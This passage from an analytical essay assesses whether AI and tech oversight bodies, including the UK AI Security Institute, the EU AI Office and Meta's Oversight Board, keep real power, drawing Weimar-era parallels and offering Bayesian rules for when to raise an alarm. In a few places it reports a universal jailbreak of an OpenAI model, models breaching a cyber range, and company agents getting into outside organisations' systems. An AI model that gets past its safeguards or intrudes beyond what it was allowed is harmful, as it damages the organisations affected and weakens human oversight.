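CISA has a formal role in the classified tests but seems to have none in the new task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the administration had left the agency out of its public discussions of the group. Experts told him that this could hamper the group's work with the companies that run essential services. The administration may have omitted CISA because the agency is weak, rather than to avoid its advice. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief at the data company Palantir, to lead the agency. A monitor can check whether CISA joins the task force once it has a confirmed head.

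Later that month Jay Clayton, the president's intelligence chief, who already had duties on AI, also took on the office of national cyber director. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, describes the assignment as temporary while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation for the post.

This looks like a merger of offices, but a much weaker one than Germany's in August 1934. All three jobs already serve the president, and none carries the power to remove the holder of another. But the merger may end disagreement between the offices. Intelligence officials often prefer to keep a newly discovered hacking technique secret so they can use it, whereas cyber defence officials have reason to warn the hospitals and power companies it threatens. Clayton can now settle that argument alone. He also runs one of the two offices that Budd had asked about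 the centre's missing reports.

If the Senate confirms Davies, the overlap between intelligence and cyber defence will end. The date to record is the day she takes over, because an interim arrangement has no fixed length.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute formally resembles the American centre. It belongs to a government department, has no regulatory powers and tests companies' models with their cooperation. Ministers can rename or close it without passing a law, and in February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", a few months before Lutnick removed "Safety" from the American centre's name. A list of warning signs that included name changes would have flagged both bodies, yet the British institute kept publishing.

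Its record in 2026 is good. OpenAI gave it GPT-5.5 before launch, and Gadinis recounts that the institute found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, and published the result. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The institute also disclosed that its own setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

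After the institute published an embarrassing finding about one model, OpenAI did not punish it by withdrawing access, and later let it test stronger models without their safeguards. The institute cannot refuse a release, so OpenAI's response to that finding is the nearest equivalent to how a company responds to a refusal.

The December report also supports OpenAI's own rating of the two models as "critical" for hacking. When a company decides for itself whether its model has become dangerous, an outside opinion is useful, especially from an institute the company doesn't pay.

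The institute could still lose all this quickly. Its access depends on goodwill, mostly from American companies, and its budget depends on ministers. A parliamentary committee called in September for a British AI bill, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come first. For now the institute has much more influence than its legal position suggests, like the German financial regulator in Gilardi and Maggetti's study.

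### The EU AI Office

The European Union has done things in the opposite order. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The makers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It may now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

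| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A commerce secretary's decision | A ministerial decision | An EU law binding in every member state |
| Can it insist on seeing a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can it keep a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Adverse findings since June 2026 | One known, published jointly | Several, the latest in December | None yet |
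| Direction during 2026 | Losing its public voice | Gaining influence | Gaining legal power, not yet tested |

The procedure can identify a body that is gaining strength, but the evidence differs between the British institute and the EU's AI Office. The institute has weak rules but a strong record of use, while the AI Office has strong rules and almost no record. Studies of central banks and regulators give reason not to assume that strong rules will be used.

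Early reports suggest that the Commission is starting to use its powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month.

The companies may have a legal defence, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) cites lawyers who think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. However, the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The drafters were probably thinking of planned trials outside the laboratory, and it is unclear whether a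 test that escapes onto the internet counts as real-world testing. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office, like OpenAI's safety committee, would have strong powers over a release but little say in what happens before it.

The AI Office is no more independent of its executive than the American centre is. Its staff work for the Commission, which also wants European companies to prosper with AI and has to deal with a US government that objects to European rules. The Commission could therefore drop the investigations for political reasons, and there might be little sign of this except a long period without news.

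The Commission is better placed to enforce its decisions. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the fine stands, national authorities collect it under their ordinary rules for enforcing debts. In October 1932, by contrast, Prussia's ministers depended on the president who had dismissed them to enforce the State Court's ruling.

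## When to raise an alarm, and what should follow

In the autumn of 1923 Germany's parliament looked almost as weak as it did in 1932. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region, and inflation had destroyed the currency. President Ebert issued one decree after another under Article 48. In November he gave the army's commander, General Hans von Seeckt, executive power across the country, and Seeckt banned the Nazi and Communist parties. The Reichstag also passed two enabling acts that year, in October and December.

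A warning in December 1923 that parliament had lost its power for good would have been wrong. Seeckt gave up his special powers at the end of February 1924, Communists and Nazis won seats in the election that May, and the Reichstag went back to passing laws. Hindenburg rarely used Article 48 before 1930.

### Why parliament recovered in 1924

| Sign | 1923–24 | 1930–33 |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinet makes law without parliament | Two enabling acts and many decrees | Decrees outnumber laws from 1931, then the Enabling Act |
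| The special powers have an end date | The October act lapsed within three weeks, and the December act ran out on 15 February 1924 | The Reichstag Fire Decree had no end date, and Hitler's government extended the Enabling Act three times |
| A chancellor loses a vote of confidence | Stresemann resigned the same day | Papen stayed |
| The national government removes a state's ministers | Saxony's parliament elected a new government within days | Papen's commissioners kept Prussia |
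| The president dissolves the Reichstag over decrees | March 1924, about three months before its term ended | July 1930, almost two years before its term ended |
| Party bans | Lifted before the next election | Permanent |

The end dates held in 1923 because the government accepted them. Gustav Stresemann, the chancellor that autumn, needed special powers as badly in November as in October. But the October act was to lapse if the parties in his cabinet changed, so when the Social Democrats left, he stopped using it and went back to asking Ebert for decrees. The December act, which the Reichstag gave to his successor, Wilhelm Marx, did not let the cabinet depart from the constitution and required it to consult a committee of fifteen deputies before issuing each decree. In 1933 the Centre Party got only a spoken promise of such a committee.

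Ebert wanted parliament to govern again. Observers could see that he and Seeckt gave back their powers while the country was still in difficulty, though they could not see his intentions. Hindenburg's advisers, by contrast, had planned from the start to govern without a majority.

The parties that supported the republic could also still assemble a majority in the Reichstag. Marx led a minority government, and the Social Democrats helped from outside it to give him the two-thirds majority he needed. But from July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so the Reichstag could not have resumed its work even if Hindenburg had invited it to.

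The recovery was not complete. A decree of January 1924 replaced juries with mixed panels of judges and lay judges, which Germany still has. When the Reichstag wanted to change some of the decrees that March, Ebert dissolved it, which gave Brüning a precedent. Each temporary grant of power also made the next one look more normal. Officials drafting Hitler's Enabling Act began by copying the act of December 1923. Schneider traces the habit of granting such powers back to August 1914, when the Reichstag let the Bundesrat, the empire's chamber of states, take measures against economic damage during the war. The Bundesrat then legislated on subjects only remotely connected to the economy.

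The most useful thing a monitor could have done in December 1923 was to note that the cabinet's special powers expired on 15 February 1924, then see on the 16th whether it had stopped using them. Special powers that end on time are strong evidence that a check on the government has survived.

### What one sign is worth

These numbers are invented, because nobody has counted how many oversight bodies stop working or how often the signs appear in sound ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of bodies are hollowed, and that a certain sign, such as a year without a published report, appears in 80 per cent of hollowed bodies and 20 per cent of sound ones.

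Among 1,000 bodies, 100 are hollowed, and 80 of those show the sign. Of the 900 sound bodies, 180 show it too. So 80 of the 260 bodies that show the sign, or 31 per cent, are hollowed. Seeing the sign about triples the probability that a body is hollowed, from 10 to 31 per cent, but the body is still more likely to be sound.

| What the monitor finds | Hollowed bodies | Sound bodies | Probability that the body is hollowed |
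|---|---|---|---|
| The sign is absent | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| One sign | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two independent signs | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Three independent signs | 51 | 7 | 88% |
| Two signs that partly share a cause | 72 | 108 | 40% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of hollowing start at 1 to 9. Each sign is four times as common in hollowed bodies as in sound ones, so if the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four. One sign raises the odds to 4 to 9, and a second raises them to 16 to 9.

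Signs are independent if, among bodies of the same kind (hollowed or sound), seeing one does not make another more likely. Often they are not independent. The American testing centre had no permanent director from July 2026, an acting head, and one man both running and supervising it. All three signs follow from one failure to appoint a director. If a vacancy always produces an acting head, then noticing the acting head leaves the probability at 31 per cent. The last row of the table shows a case of partial dependence, in which the second sign appears in 90 per cent of the hollowed bodies that already show the first and 60 per cent of the sound ones that do.

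Before adding up signs, a monitor should therefore ask whether a single event could have caused them all. A vacancy may share a cause with a late report, but probably not with a refusal that the company ignored.

The result also depends heavily on the share of bodies assumed to be hollowed at the start. If it is 1 per cent, a single sign raises the probability to 4 per cent, and two independent signs raise it to 14 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, one sign raises the probability to 63 per cent. A monitor can't get this starting figure from the German case, but can reasonably set it higher for a body that has just refused something important than for one that nobody has reason to weaken.

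### False alarms and late ones

A monitor who watches one body for years will probably see a warning sign even if nothing is wrong. If a sound body has a 20 per cent chance of showing the sign in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in five years is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 per cent.

A false public warning that a regulator has lost its independence can drive away staff, give its opponents a reason to close it, and lead people to ignore later warnings. Worse, an alarm can become an excuse for removing checks. Papen justified his seizure of Prussia by the danger to public order, and the Reichstag Fire Decree was a response to an alarm about a Communist rising. A warning is safest when it leads to more power for courts, parliaments or the public, and it should not give the office-holder emergency powers.

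Let *p* be the probability that the body is hollowed, *C* the harm from a false alarm and *L* the harm from staying silent about a real failure. Raising the alarm does less expected harm than silence when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *L*). If silence about a real failure does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 20 per cent, and one sign from the table is enough. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the monitor needs two independent signs.

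The amount of evidence needed should therefore depend on the action. Asking a board for the date of its last meeting takes almost no effort, so a single weak sign justifies it. Demanding that the directors resign does a lot of harm if the monitor is wrong, so it should wait for stronger evidence, something like the board refusing a request and being ignored.

A loss that nobody can reverse raises *L* and lowers the threshold. The usual reason for waiting is that more evidence will arrive, but that doesn't help if the people who could act on it are losing the power to do so. By the end of 1932 only Hindenburg could still remove a chancellor, and nobody could have acted on a warning that took another two years to confirm. When fewer checks still work, a monitor should demand less evidence before warning about the next one.

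### Who should watch

A monitor can lose its independence in the same ways as the body it watches, so it should go through the same procedure. Its readers need to know who pays it, who appoints its staff and what happened the last time it displeased a funder.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked AI companies to take in outside evaluators who keep full editorial control. They said companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings. They also called for several such organisations in each company, and for differences between their conclusions to be made public.

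Most of these rules are easy to check, but they leave out ties between the evaluators themselves. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. Some people are also connected to several of them. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

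Shared donors and former colleagues matter even if everyone involved is honest. Four evaluators with these ties may have the same blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence to outsiders than agreement among four unconnected evaluators. But donors who fear AI have little reason to want a danger hidden. Their influence is more likely to produce false alarms than silence, whereas former ties to a company could produce either.

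The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a separate institute of about fourteen scholars, with a budget of roughly $12 million a year, to study whether safety rules constrain companies. The paper argues against putting such a monitor inside government because politicians can easily repurpose it, as they did the American AI Safety Institute. The proposed institute would not need access to companies' models, so companies couldn't punish it by withdrawing access. But it also couldn't find out what they leave unpublished, such as whether OpenAI's safety committee knew about its agents' behaviour before July 2026.

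Another idea is to choose watchers who would lose money by being wrong. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals that let developers pick among private certifiers, because certifiers would have a reason to please their customers. It would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. This should work best for accidents that are common enough to price. An insurer has no claims history for a loss of control over a powerful system, and would go bankrupt before it could pay for a catastrophe.

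Monitors need checking too, however oversight is arranged. The easiest safeguard is for them to publish the facts they rely on, especially dates, vacancies, votes and refusals, so that outsiders can repeat their analysis.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest test of a private oversight body at a large technology company. The company, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018 to review its decisions about what people may post, and the Board chose its first cases in 2020. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside Facebook had accepted that executives should not make such consequential decisions on their own. Several Board members, including Suzanne Nossel in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), now offer its experience as a guide for AI companies.

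The Board has issued more than 200 rulings on individual posts, and Meta has to obey them. For example, when the Board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, Meta restored the video. The Board's policy recommendations don't bind Meta, which only has to answer them in public. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the Board's recommendations in whole or part, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* by Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two Board members.

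A high adoption rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta keeps the largest decisions for itself. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board sharply criticised the changes in April but had no power to reverse them.

The Board has become more independent in choosing its members. A founding member writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own.

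Funding is the Oversight Board's weakest point. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back what it has given, but it decides how much to give next. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists the commitments as $130 million at the start, $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly, planned further cuts, might stop paying after 2028 and was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

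On 28 May the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that its operations were secure through 2028. But Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta had handed over only half of the money for 2028, which was a smaller sum than for earlier years. The Board would also like to work for AI companies, which could give it other income, but Meta had not moved forward on the changes this would require to the Board's legal documents. Carozza also said that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to the Board and answering questions about them, so the Board relies on the company's cooperation as well as its money.

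The procedure gives a mixed result. The Board's binding power over single posts still works, but the Board has fewer cases and less money, and it can't replace its funder without the funder's help. The cuts came after its harshest public criticism of Meta, which might suggest punishment. But Platformer's sources blamed changed priorities and a tight budget, and Meta was cutting costs elsewhere to pay for AI. A monitor could not have known in April 2026 whether the cuts were punishment. Even so, a public warning was reasonable because the Board was negotiating for its survival. It is also unclear whether the press report helped produce the extra money, because the talks had already begun.

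Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create oversight bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, members who can be removed only for cause, and published reasons for decisions. They note that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust operates with almost no transparency, and they cite Nossel's point that nothing enforces the "constitution" Anthropic has written for Claude. The advice is sensible, though it comes from members of a board that hopes to work for AI companies.

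Meta's obedience to its board on posts is poor evidence that an AI company would obey a similar board on a release. The main reason is that restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars. It would be better to fund such a board for many years in advance, starting before the first dispute.

### What a warning can set off

A warning helps only if somebody can act on it. Some remedies take effect automatically, while others need someone who is authorized and willing to use them.

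**Expiry clauses** make special powers end unless someone renews them. The same kind of clause worked in 1923 and failed in 1933, when Hitler's government and its lawyers decided for themselves that Hugenberg's departure had not ended the Enabling Act. France's 1958 constitution lets the president rule by decree in an emergency, though he may not dissolve the National Assembly during that time. Charles de Gaulle took these powers in April 1961 after a revolt by generals in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. The US Congress repeatedly renewed several surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act until three of them lapsed in March 2020.

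Expiry therefore works best with a fixed date, a renewal vote by people who don't benefit from the power, and a judge who can rule that the date has passed. A company could apply the same rules to its own exceptions, such as permission to use an unreleased model without the usual safeguards.

**Duties to publish** make a missing report a warning sign. If a law had required the American testing centre to report every quarter, the pause of June 2026 would have shown up as a missed deadline, without a leak to the press. But publication alone doesn't stop anyone from removing checks on power. Germany's law gazette printed the decrees and laws that removed the country's checks, and by 1933 no reader had the power to do anything about them. A duty to publish should therefore specify who receives the report and what that person may do if it doesn't arrive.

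**Vacancy rules** address the easiest way to disable a board, which is to leave its seats empty. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, has five seats. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* noted that vacancies had often stopped it from operating. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its members, leaving it with one member and no quorum.

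A vacancy rule should hurt whoever gains from the empty seat. For instance, another body could make the appointment after ninety days, or a company could lose the right to release its most dangerous models until the seat is filled. The German amendment of 1932, under which Erwin Bumke should have stood in for a dead president, shows the weakness of such rules. It was clear and automatic, but Hitler's cabinet had the power to make laws and used it to override the amendment the night before Hindenburg died.

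**Standing to sue** is the right to take a dispute to a judge. The Weimar Reichstag couldn't bring an ordinary suit against the president or cabinet. Prussia could, but it depended on the president to enforce the judgment. At AI companies the right mostly belongs to investors. Delaware, where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are incorporated, lets shareholders sue directors of a public benefit corporation who fail to balance profit against its public purpose. They must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing made such a suit possible for many more people. Shareholders have hardly ever used this right at other companies, however, and the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Shareholders who want higher profits also have no reason to complain about too little caution.

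**Attorneys general** can act for the public without owning shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI, including its memorandum with California, while its restructuring still depended on the two offices. They have less leverage now that the restructuring is finished, and they have many other cases.

The Centre Party lost its bargaining power in 1933 by voting for the Enabling Act before it had secured its conditions. According to Brüning's account, as reported by Schneider, he and three colleagues drafted an amendment in the days before the vote to restore civil and political liberties. The German Nationalists were to introduce it, but the plan collapsed when 22 of their deputies threatened to join the Nazis. The Centre then settled for a letter in which Hitler would promise to withdraw the parts of the Reichstag Fire Decree that restricted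 those liberties. Konstantin von Neurath, the foreign minister, had suggested putting the agreements with the party in writing. The Centre voted yes without the letter. Holders should get their conditions into the binding text before they consent.

### What West Germany changed in 1949

The drafters of West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of May 1949, knew how the Weimar constitution had failed and tried to close most of its gaps.

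| Weakness before 1933 | Rule in the Basic Law |
|---|---|
| Parties could remove a chancellor without agreeing on another | Parliament removes a chancellor only by electing a successor (Art. 67) |
| An elected president could dissolve parliament and rule by decree | A special assembly elects the president, who has no power to rule by decree and can dissolve parliament in only two situations |
| Four-ninths of the deputies could amend the constitution | An amendment needs two-thirds of all members of both chambers (Art. 79) |
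| Laws could depart from the constitution without changing its text | An amendment must expressly change the text (Art. 79) |
| Parliament could hand over lawmaking in general terms | A law that lets ministers make rules must define their content, purpose and extent (Art. 80) |
| A large enough majority could abolish anything | No majority may abolish human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the federal system (Arts. 1, 20 and 79) |
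| Parliament could not sue the government, and the president enforced the court's rulings | Parliament, parties in it and citizens can go to a constitutional court, which can decide who carries out its judgment |

The best-known reform, the constructive vote of no confidence, probably mattered least. None of the four chancellors who left office between 1930 and January 1933 fell to a vote of no confidence. Parliament has used the rule only twice. In 1972 the opposition fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, after East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one deputy to keep him in office. In 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. The rule has kept governments stable between elections, but weakening the president addressed more of what went wrong after 1930.

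There is better evidence for the constitutional court. In 1961 it ruled that Konrad Adenauer's government had no right to set up its own television company. Adenauer told parliament that his cabinet considered the judgment wrong, but he obeyed it, and the station never broadcast. A monitor should look for cases like this, in which a powerful leader obeys a ruling he disagrees with.

The limits on dissolving parliament proved easier to get around. A president may dissolve it if the chancellor loses a vote of confidence, and Kohl in 1982 and Gerhard Schröder in 2005 arranged to lose such votes even though each had a majority. The court let both dissolutions stand.

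It is hard to say how much these rules contributed to the stability that followed. West Germany also had fast economic growth, fewer and larger parties, Allied troops on its soil, and voters who remembered the dictatorship. No chancellor has yet tried to rule against the constitution with a mass movement behind him, so the strictest provisions remain largely untested. Hungary adopted both a constructive vote of no confidence and a strong constitutional court around 1990, but Orbán overcame them with one two-thirds majority in a single chamber. In Germany he would also have needed two-thirds of the votes of the state governments, and the unamendable articles would have given the court grounds to reject his amendments.

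The drafters had left the constitutional court's size and its judges' terms to ordinary law, which a simple majority could change. Events in Hungary and Poland later made this gap obvious. In December 2024 parliament moved both rules into the Basic Law. It also provided that if one chamber fails to elect a new judge in time, the other may do so. Judges whose terms have ended stay until a successor takes over. In July 2025 a dispute within the governing coalition made the Bundestag put off the election of three judges. The outgoing judges stayed on and kept the bench full until the Bundestag elected their successors that September.
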